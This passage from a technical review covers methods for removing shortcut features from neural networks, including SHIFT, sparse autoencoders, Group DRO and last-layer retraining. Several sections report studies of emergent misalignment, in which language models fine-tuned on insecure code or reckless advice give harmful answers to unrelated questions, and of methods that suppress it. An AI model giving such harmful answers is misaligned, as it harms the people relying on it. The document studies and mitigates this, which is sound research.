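| Other components have restored most of the shortcut | 4.1 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| The intended mechanism needed the removed parts | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the last row, *v* has fallen sharply, so the removal would pass a test for the shortcut alone. The calculation assumes that the two contributions are additive. If they interact, *u* and *v* are only averages, though a large fall in *u* is still a warning.

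Ordinary held-out data cannot replace the conflicting versions. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In training, a model could either count the opening and closing brackets or check that they were properly nested. The two rules gave different answers only on shifted examples such as ")(". Ablating a head had effects on ordinary strings that correlated only weakly with its effects on shifted ones. Some heads had attention that tracked the nesting and were typical of models that followed the nesting rule, yet they suppressed that rule, so a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to whether to keep it.

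The experiments on BERT and on self-repair suggest how to carry out the test:

1. Ablate all the candidate components together as well as one at a time, since joint effects can be much larger than separate ones.
2. Replace each component's output with its average over both versions of the pairs, not with zero.
3. Ablate the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers, to check that the effect is specific to the candidates.
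4. If *v* remains high, look for backups by measuring which components matter more after the ablation, then repeat the test with those removed too.
5. Keep some kinds of conflict out of the search and use them only for the final check. One of the pruned BERT models would have passed a test on "if" clauses and failed one on subject-object swaps.

A hundred pairs would be enough to reveal damage as severe as BERT's. With accuracy near 45%, the standard error on 100 examples is about 5 points, and removing the head in layer 4 lowered accuracy by 41 points. An improvement of 8 points, like the one on "if" clauses from removing head 10 in layer 10, could easily be chance in a sample that small.

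## Does removing human-readable features work better than removing weights?

When the shortcut and the intended rule agree on every training example, no search over masks can tell them apart. A person could if the network's parts had labels such as "grass" and "cow", but weights have no labels, and a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore tried removing features instead of weights. Features are directions in a network's activations that each stand for roughly one concept.

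### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as sums of features. Let *x* be the list of numbers that represents one word at some layer of a language model. The autoencoder splits it into

*x* = Σ*f*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b* + *ε*

Each *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is a fixed direction of length 1, *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is zero or positive and measures how active feature *i* is, *b* is a constant, and *ε* is the error, the part of *x* that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training reduces the error while penalizing active features, so only a few features are active at once. The full set of features, called the dictionary, is usually much larger than the set of neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 64 features for every dimension of the activations in Pythia-70M, a small language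 model.

A person labels a feature by reading the passages where it is most active and checking which words it makes the model more likely to produce. For a biography of a female nurse, *x* might include a "female" feature with a coefficient of 3 and a "hospital" feature with a coefficient of 2. Ablating the "female" feature sets its coefficient to 0 and leaves the "hospital" coefficient at 2, whereas switching off a neuron that responds to both concepts would weaken both.

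### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used such features to repair classifiers, in a method they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming):

1. **Find the features that the classifier uses.** The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's loss, *m*, when *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is set to zero. Measuring this separately for every feature would be slow, but −*f*<sub>*i*</sub> · ∂*m*/∂*f*<sub>*i*</sub> approximates it for many features at once. SHIFT uses a more accurate version that averages the gradient over several values of *f*<sub>*i*</sub>.
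2. **Judge them.** A person inspects each influential feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. **Ablate** the irrelevant ones.
4. **Retrain** the classifier on the original data, if necessary.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The researchers trained one linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M and another on those of Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. They found 67 influential features in Pythia and judged 55 irrelevant to the task. In Gemma, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant.

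In the table, "gender" is the share of answers that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. It should be about 50%.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
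| Neurons chosen with test-type labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Features chosen with test-type labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

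With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT's training set contained no male nurses or female professors. In the concept bottleneck, an alternative method, the classifier's only input is how closely a biography matches a list of concepts.

The third row is the most direct comparison between features and neurons. Marks and colleagues couldn't run SHIFT on neurons because people could interpret hardly any of them. Instead, they ablated the neurons with the largest effect on gender predictions, which they found using balanced data that SHIFT doesn't need. Even with this advantage, ablating neurons helped much less than SHIFT in Pythia and did harm in Gemma, because the neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about profession.

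This comparison removed as many neurons as features, which may favour features. On a grammar task, about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Removing 55 neurons may therefore not have been enough to eliminate the shortcut, though removing more would also have removed more information about profession.

SHIFT without retraining removed nearly all of Gemma's reliance on gender but left its worst-group accuracy at 50.0%. One likely reason is that the classifier's threshold was set when the gender features were present. Setting those features to zero shifts every score, so biographies near the threshold can be misclassified. Retraining the linear classifier on the ablated activations corrects the threshold and gives more weight to the remaining features.

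Retraining on the same biased biographies did not bring the shortcut back, because the linear classifier no longer had access to the gender features. It also helped that the language models had already learned about professions from general text, but the network in the dominoes experiment had little opportunity to learn about coats and dresses before it came to rely on the shortcut. SHIFT's success is therefore good evidence that removing features can repair a classifier built on a pretrained model, and weaker evidence that it can repair a network trained from scratch on biased data.

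### Replications and benchmarks

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Gemma models and extended it to one with 9 billion parameters. They also introduced a cheaper way to find influential features, CircuitLasso. It fits a linear model that predicts the answer from the features at one layer, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. A person then reads the features with the largest coefficients and removes those related to gender. The results on the 9-billion-parameter model were as follows:

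| Method | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Linear probe on a few features | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.7% | 90.5% |

SHIFT's result replicates on the larger model, but several simpler methods do equally well. CircuitLasso with retraining took 125 seconds of computing, compared with 1,056 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spent reading features. All the successful methods use concepts or autoencoder features, so readable units seem to matter more than tracing a circuit through many layers.

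Researchers have also turned SHIFT into an automated test of autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) scores an autoencoder by the share of the lost accuracy that ablating its features recovers:

score = (*A*<sub>ablated</sub> − *A*<sub>original</sub>) / (*A*<sub>balanced</sub> − *A*<sub>original</sub>)

*A*<sub>balanced</sub> is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The formula gives 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma-2-2B when applied to the accuracies that Marks and colleagues obtained without retraining.

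*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model in place of the human judge. Scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, so the judge had only a modest effect on how the autoencoders compared. But the judge reviewed features already selected for their connection to a known shortcut. The benchmark measures how cleanly an autoencoder isolates gender, and provides little evidence about whether a person would notice an unexpected shortcut.

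### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) removes a concept while the model is learning, whereas SHIFT repairs a classifier after training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) look for unwanted concepts either with an autoencoder or by using principal component analysis to extract the main directions in which a model's activations change during ordinary fine-tuning. A person reads text that strongly activates each direction and chooses which directions to remove. The researchers then fine-tune the original model again with those directions projected out.

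For an activation *h* and an unwanted direction *v* of length 1, the projection is

*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

If *h* = (5, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), then *v* · *h* = 3 and *h*′ = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along *v*. For several directions, the formula is *h*′ = *h* − *VV*<sup>T</sup>*h*, where the columns of *V* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as those directions.

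During training, the same projection applies to the gradient *g* that flows back through this point:

*g*′ = *g* − (*v* · *g*)*v*

The model therefore cannot lower the loss by writing the concept along *v* in earlier layers or reading it there in later ones. This also counteracts gradient starvation. If the projection prevents the shortcut from raising the right answer's score, the training signal for learning other features stays strong until the model finds another way to get the answer. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the projection.

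kh4dien and colleagues tried this on emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The directions they removed were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. Using principal components, CAFT reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models could still write insecure code. Autoencoder features helped less. The reduction was not just a result of learning less, because models trained on fewer examples were more misaligned at the same level of skill in writing insecure code. The version presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives the overall reduction as tenfold, without loss of performance on the training task.

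The CAFT experiments also included two tasks in which a shortcut gave the right answer on every training example and the wrong answer on every test example. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted the grammar of a sentence, but in training the gender associated with a profession gave the same answer. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, for instance one about sport and one about sentiment, and the model had to learn which one to answer. In some cases, CAFT raised test accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. On these tasks, removing autoencoder features worked better than removing principal components.

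In an early workshop version, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues removed the shortcut completely in the gender task and succeeded in 12 of 16 combinations of questions. One failure in the later work involved distinguishing questions about subject-verb agreement from questions about pronouns. kh4dien and colleagues could not find features that separated these two concepts. They also expect training on examples of good behaviour to work better for emergent misalignment when such examples are available.

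### How much disappears with the concept

The projection can remove more than the developer wants. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper found the directions by comparing the unmodified model's activations on identical responses that followed an instruction describing the speaker as either reckless or careful. Projecting these directions out during fine-tuning on reckless advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

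But the model also stopped giving the reckless advice it was being trained to give, and its score on this task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Both scores were based on a judge's rating of how well aligned the answers were, so the second result is partly a consequence of the first. Still, the drop suggests why kh4dien and colleagues had an easier task. A model can write insecure code without representing a reckless speaker, but giving reckless medical advice may depend on that representation.

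Nadaf's experiments also compare removal from activations with removal from weights:

- Blocking changes to the weights along the same directions had no effect, with misalignment at 26.6% compared with 26.7% in the unblocked run.
- Three edits to the weights after fine-tuning all failed. In one, the part removed was only 0.3% of the total change that fine-tuning had made to the weights.
- Projecting the directions out of the activations after fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment.

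These results favour intervening on activations, and doing so during training. They do not rule out weight edits, because all three edits converted the activation directions into weight directions in a similar way, and a different set of weight directions appeared to carry much more of the change. The blocked-weight runs also trained fewer parts of the model than the runs with projected activations.

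Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, discourage a concept instead of deleting it. They start from a normal model and a misaligned one, and look for autoencoder features that can both cause misalignment in the first model when strengthened and reduce it in the second when weakened. (For some features, the directions are reversed.) They then fine-tune the normal model with an added penalty. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is

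max(0, *f*<sub>current</sub> − *f*<sub>original</sub>)²

The penalty applies only when fine-tuning makes a feature more active than it was originally. Penalizing 20 features chosen using financial advice reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data. Performance on the harmful training tasks fell by only 4%. A model can therefore sometimes learn to give reckless advice without becoming generally misaligned, and a selective penalty may preserve more than a complete projection. The misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through features outside the chosen set.

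BLOCK-EM needs questions that reveal the misalignment, so it is less useful against a shortcut nobody has noticed. CAFT doesn't need such questions, though it may also use a model that ordinary fine-tuning has made misaligned. A person looks for unwanted concepts using only the fine-tuning data or that model's answers to generic prompts.

Emergent misalignment is also an unreliable test of these methods. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because their responses differed in length from the others. Stopping fine-tuning early may be enough in many cases. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it usually avoided misalignment while retaining over 90% of task performance. It worked for insecure code but not for reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and could not be separated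 from learning the task.

### Deciding in advance where a concept goes

Gradient routing avoids the search for a concept by controlling where the network learns it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method in which the developer chooses, for each training example, which parts of the network may learn from it. If *h* is a layer's output and *m* is a mask of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

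*m* ⊙ *h* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ stop(*h*)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and stop(*h*) has the same value as *h* but blocks the gradient, so the output is unchanged but only the entries marked 1 pass gradients back. With the mask (1, 0), for example, both neurons contribute to the answer, but the gradient flows back only through the first. A developer could use such masks to confine what the network learns from certain examples to a chosen region, then delete that region later.

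CAFT requires a person to recognize a concept inside a trained model. Gradient routing instead requires labeled data, and the developer has to choose which part of the network to use before training. Gradient routing suits a capability that comes from separate documents, such as texts about a dangerous subject. Shortcuts are harder to confine because the same example often teaches both the shortcut and the intended rule. For example, a photograph of a cow on grass has to train the part of the network that will recognize cows, but it could also teach that part about grass. Photographs of grass without cows could be routed elsewhere, but the rest of the network could still learn the shortcut from the cow pictures.

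### Neurons in language models

Two studies from 2025 nevertheless removed or overwrote neurons in language models without trying to label them. Ali, Katz and colleagues, in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), looked for neurons that make a model confident for reasons specific to one dataset. They used integrated gradients, which estimates a neuron's influence by increasing its weight *w* gradually from zero:

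influence = *w* ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (∂*M*/∂*w* at *αw*) d*α*

Here *M* is the score of the model's preferred answer, whether or not that answer is right. The method ranks the neurons by their average influence over ten examples from a task, tries pruning the top 5% to 40% in each layer, and keeps the version that is most accurate on the same ten examples.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised test accuracy from 75.2% to 82.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 88.8% to 95.2% on a test of cause and effect. Random pruning made almost no difference. All three newer models improved on all six English benchmarks. BoolQ accuracy varied little across five random choices of the ten examples, averaging 82.9% with a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

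These gains show that some influential neurons can hurt performance on a task. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts or unseen conditions, since both the ten examples and the test questions came from the target task. In a test of eight further languages on Llama 2, the researchers also chose neurons separately for each language. The search covers 256 versions (32 layers times eight pruning levels), but accuracy on ten examples can take only eleven values, so the search often has to choose among tied versions. Nobody established what the pruned neurons respond to. Pruning influential neurons also worked better when the model had answered the ten BoolQ examples correctly (85.3%) than when it had answered them wrongly (79.8%), so the method does not simply find neurons that cause mistakes.

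Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, studied models that had seen a benchmark's test questions in training, a problem called contamination. They scored groups of neurons by two criteria: overwriting them should lower the score of a contaminated model, and it should have little effect on an uncontaminated one. They selected about 5,000 neurons, roughly 1% of the total, and replaced their activations with those of the original base model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA2-7B's scores changed as follows:

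| Additional training | Original score | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% |
| GSM8K's legitimate training set | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| Unrelated instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% |

Replacing activations removed about four fifths of the gain that the model in the third row got from seeing the test questions five times. It also removed nearly two fifths of the gain from legitimate training. Zhu and colleagues attribute this second lost gain to learning the benchmark's format, but it could also include real mathematical skill, because the replacement activations come from a model without this training.

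Intervening on the selected neurons also reduced the effect of contamination with other benchmarks. A model trained five times on questions from MAWPS, another set of mathematics problems, saw its MAWPS score fall from 83.2% to 38.5%. But suppressing memorized answers did not make the models better at new problems. For the four models trained on GSM8K test questions or paraphrases of them, accuracy on MAWPS fell by 0.4 points on average. The study aimed to correct inflated scores, and it provides no evidence that this kind of removal improves generalization.

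### Keeping only stable components

Another way to avoid relying on labels is to keep components that a search selects consistently. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, start with images of one class, such as crocodiles, and any method for finding the circuit that recognizes them. They run the method on 1,000 random subsets of the images. A component enters the certified circuit only if it appears in more than a chosen share of the runs, *τ*. If each image has a probability *p* of being left out of a subset, the decisions about which components are clearly in or clearly out stay the same after any

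*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*⌋

additions, deletions or substitutions of images, with 99.9% confidence. The brackets mean rounding down. The main image experiments used *τ* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, which gives *r* = 1, so the guarantee covered a change to a single image. Raising *p* to 0.9 would extend it to five changes, but each subset would then contain only about a tenth of the images.

Certified circuits were much more accurate than ordinary ones on out-of-distribution images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, certified circuits from a ResNet-101 image classifier reached 94% accuracy, ordinary circuits 60%, and the full network 7%. The certified circuit for digital watches omitted neurons that responded to hands and wrists, which often appear with watches but don't define them.

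However, Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. Comparing a circuit's score with the full network's is therefore a misleading measure of repair, because the full network has to choose among all classes. The language experiments don't have this problem, and their improvements were smaller. On the harder of two versions of a name-completion task, certified circuits in GPT-2 reached 91% on shifted prompts, compared with 85% for ordinary circuits and 79% for the full model.

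Stability also can't identify a shortcut that is always present. If every cow in the dataset stands on grass, every random subset shows cows only on grass, so a neuron that detects grass will keep appearing in the circuits. Certification is more likely to remove cues that occur in only some images.

### Incomplete dictionaries and misleading labels

SHIFT removes only the features the autoencoder has found. The error term *ε* stays in the model and may contain part of the shortcut. Marks and colleagues found that the errors carried a lot of useful information, since removing them from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) introduces autoencoders trained on a particular subject, which recovered rare features that a general autoencoder had left in the error. In the biography experiment, these additional features were important in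 the classifier's circuit. A better autoencoder can therefore reveal more features to remove, but nobody can be sure that it has found them all.

Projection instead removes everything along the chosen direction, including any part of the error that points that way. But feature directions are not generally perpendicular, so it also removes parts of other concepts. If the "female" and "nurse" directions have a cosine of 0.6 between them, projecting out "female" shortens a "nurse" activation from length 1 to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. SHIFT subtracts only the activity assigned to the "female" feature, so it avoids this loss but can leave some gender information behind.

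A feature's label may also be wrong. People usually label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, but it may respond weakly to something else. A feature labelled "female" could also help recognize nursing terms, so removing it would damage the intended mechanism. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels can vary between annotators and tasks. Automated labelling reduces the work, but kh4dien and colleagues found it less effective than human interpretation.

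All this assumes that a person can recognize the shortcut. That was easy in the biography experiment, where most people would agree that gender should not determine whether someone is classified as a nurse. It is harder when people disagree about whether a cue is relevant. In the skin-cancer example, a feature that detects ink marks is clearly suspicious, but one that detects an unfamiliar texture may be responding to a camera artefact or an early sign of disease.

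Recognizing the shortcut also makes other repairs possible. Once someone notices gender features in the classifier, they can swap names and pronouns in the biographies to create examples of male nurses and female professors. They can use these examples to test whether the removal worked and to train the model.

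## How does removal compare with reweighting and retraining?

Removal is worthwhile only if it works better than simpler methods that use the same knowledge about the shortcut. The main alternatives are balancing the training data, training on the worst-performing group, and refitting only the network's last layer.

### Training on balanced groups

The four groups in Waterbirds have 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images. In ordinary training, the smallest group (waterbirds on land) makes up about 1% of the examples. Group-balanced sampling picks a group at random and then an image from that group, so each group makes up a quarter of the examples. Each image of a waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as each image in the largest group. A cruder version discards images until every group has 56.

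Balanced sampling does not guarantee balanced results, because some groups are harder to learn. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, works on the results directly. It looks for the weights *θ* that minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> (1/*n*<sub>*g*</sub>) Σ<sub>*i* in *g*</sub> ℓ(*θ*; *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

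Here *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number of training examples in group *g*, and ℓ is the loss on one example. Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group an influence *q*<sub>*g*</sub> that changes gradually:

1. Draw an example from some group and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's *q*<sub>*g*</sub> by exp(*η* × loss), where *η* is a small step size, and rescale all the influences to add up to 1.
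3. Update the network's weights, scaling the step by *q*<sub>*g*</sub>.

Suppose two groups start with equal influence and have losses of 2 and 0.1. With *η* = 0.1, one update on each changes their influence to about 0.55 and 0.45.

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorizes the small groups, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is nothing left to rebalance. With standard settings, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues got it to work by keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. A weight-decay penalty 1,000 times the usual strength raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, and stopping training early instead raised it to 88.3%.

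They also added *C*/√*n*<sub>*g*</sub> to each group's loss, because small groups are the easiest to memorize. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods using the same networks and the same search over penalties and stopping times. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

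| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Group-balanced sampling | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Balanced sampling alone gave more than 85% of the improvement on both datasets. But it failed on MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, where words such as "never" are a shortcut for recognizing contradictions. It scored 64.8% there, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for Group DRO.

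### Refitting only the last layer

Both methods train the whole network and need a group label for every training example. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheaper method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data, without group labels.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's features into scores for each class, and discard that layer.
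3. Fit a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group.

For the third step, they fitted the new layer on ten different balanced subsets of the validation images and averaged the results. They also penalized the layer's weights to reduce its reliance on irrelevant features.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These results are close to Group DRO's, but the comparison isn't fully matched because DFR fits its last layer to validation images that Group DRO uses only to choose settings. The Group DRO figures also come from an earlier report by Sagawa and colleagues.

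DFR overlaps with removal. If a feature responds only to the background, giving it a weight of zero has the same effect as pruning it. DFR can also strengthen a feature that responds to the bird, which a mask of ones and zeros can't do. But a mask can switch off parts of earlier layers, which DFR leaves unchanged.

Like removal, DFR works only if the network has learned something about the intended rule. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the same kinds of birds appeared on a plain grey background. The network had therefore learned to recognize the birds, although some of the useful features may have come from its earlier training on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

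Their domino experiments, which did not use pretrained weights, qualify the conclusion that Pagliardini and colleagues drew from similar images. When the top digit always predicted the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. But a new last layer fitted on balanced data could distinguish the bottom pictures well when they were digits or clothes, so the network had represented the bottom picture without using it. For cars and trucks, the new layer worked well only when the original training data included some examples where the top digit pointed to the wrong label.

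A model that scores at chance on examples where the shortcut and the intended feature conflict may still represent the intended feature. Refitting the last layer takes little compute and can check for this before a search for masks begins. A successful refit doesn't show that the model already has a working mechanism for using the feature, because fitting the new layer requires labelled, balanced data.

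### Why it succeeds

Some researchers had found that last-layer retraining helped even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their results did not support their first hypothesis, which was that ordinary training squeezes each class's features into a tight cluster around the majority group, and that fresh data lets the new layer find a better boundary. The features did not collapse in this way during a normal training run, and the distance between examples and the boundary did not predict accuracy.

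They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the original training data and in the data used to retrain the last layer, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. A retrained network performed much like one trained from the start on data with the same balance as the retraining data.

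This also explains why some methods that use no group labels succeed. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, weights each example in proportion to exp(−*γp*), where *p* is the probability that the original network gives the right answer. With *γ* = 4, an example with *p* = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with *p* = 0.9. Conflicting examples tend to have low *p*, so the method balances the groups without identifying them.

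The information about which cue to rely on therefore comes from the data, as in the mask searches. But perfect balance is not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MNLI fell slightly as the groups approached equal size.

### Where it falls short

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical data and found that a network can have better worst-group accuracy and still be susceptible to the shortcut. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, traced one cause of this in image networks. They used domino images that pair a digit, the shortcut, with a photograph, the intended cue. To measure how much each half mattered, they replaced it with the same half of another image and added up the changes in the network's output. If replacing the photograph changes the output by 7 and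 replacing the digit by 3, the photograph's share is 70%.

| Network | Photograph's share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR, also retraining the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Chew and Wang's method | 95.2% |
| Trained on dominoes with uninformative digits | 95.6% |

The problem lies in global average pooling, a step in which many image networks average each detector's activity over the whole picture before the last layer. Suppose a detector has an activation of 4 at the photograph and 6 at the digit. The last layer receives only the average, 5, so it has to keep both signals or discard both. Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a weighted one and learned the weights for each image from the balanced data. In this example, a weight of 1 on the photograph and 0 on the digit would pass only the 4 to the last layer.

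This fix also did better than DFR on other benchmarks. It should help most when the shortcut and the intended cue are in different parts of the image, as in dominoes. It should help less when the shortcut is a colour cast over the whole image, because there is no clean region to select.

Kirichenko and colleagues found another limit when they tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely on shape instead of texture. They tested it on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counted how often it followed the shape. The original network did so 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Both methods lowered accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures, from 76.0% for the original network to 65.1% for the refitted one and 60.3% for the fully trained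 one.

### A matched comparison with removal

Most papers on removal use different networks and settings from papers on the alternatives. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) applies several repairs to the same biased networks. Most of these networks were trained on only 800 images, with eight in each minority group.

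Delzer and Bender tested a removal method called P-ClArC, which deletes a direction from the network's activations. It finds the direction by comparing images of one class with and without the shortcut, for example smiling people with a bold or a faint watermark. Like CAFT, it projects out this direction *v*, but it then adds back (*v* · *z*)*v*, where *z* is the average activation without the shortcut, so every image has the same component along *v*. Delzer and Bender also fine-tuned the layers after this step, so their results don't isolate the effect of removal.

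The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups with equal weight. The shortcuts were background brightness for Squares, a watermark for Smiling, gender for Blond, the hospital's colour cast for Tumour tissue, and size for Follicles. The shortcut predicted both classes in some versions and only one in others.

| Task | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | Counterfactual examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
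| Squares, both classes | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Squares, one class | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, both classes | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, one class | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 86.6% |
| Blond, both classes | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 79.1% |
| Blond, one class | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 87.2% |
| Tumour tissue, both classes | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 78.7% |
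| Tumour tissue, one class | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 83.9% |

P-ClArC beat DFR in seven of the nine settings and Group DRO in six. But on worst-group accuracy, it beat Group DRO in four settings, lost in four and tied in one.

The conditions put DFR at a disadvantage. In every task except Follicles, it had only 32 balanced images, all from the network's training data, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend new images for this step. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 balanced images, it beat P-ClArC by six points. Removal may therefore have an advantage only when conflicting examples are very scarce. But the evidence is noisy, because most of the validation sets used to choose settings had only two images per minority group.

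The last column shows Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, a form of retraining that had the best average accuracy in six settings. It creates training examples in which the shortcut conflicts with the correct label. An image generator alters a training picture until the biased network changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, if the generator makes the watermark bolder on a picture of an unsmiling person and the network then answers "smiling", the method adds the altered picture to the training set with the label "not smiling".

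In a real application, the teacher would be a human expert. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data instead, which gave this method information that the others lacked. The method left accuracy unchanged on one version of the tumour task.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | Labels for the shortcut | Conflicting examples | A person's judgement | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
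| Group-balanced sampling | All training examples | Yes | Naming the shortcut | Training the whole network |
| Group DRO | All training examples | Yes | Naming the shortcut | Several full training runs to choose settings |
| DFR | A small balanced set | Yes | Naming the shortcut | Fitting one layer, often in minutes |
| Contrastive weight pruning | None for the search, which guesses the conflicts | Yes, at least a few | Deciding that the guesses are plausible | A second network, a mask search and fine-tuning |
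| BISE | All training examples, or guesses from a second network | Yes | Naming the shortcut, if using labels | A mask search |
| P-ClArC | A representative sample | Images with and without the shortcut in at least one class | Naming the shortcut | Finding a direction, usually followed by fine-tuning |
| SHIFT | None | No | Reading and judging dozens of features | A sparse autoencoder and a new linear classifier |

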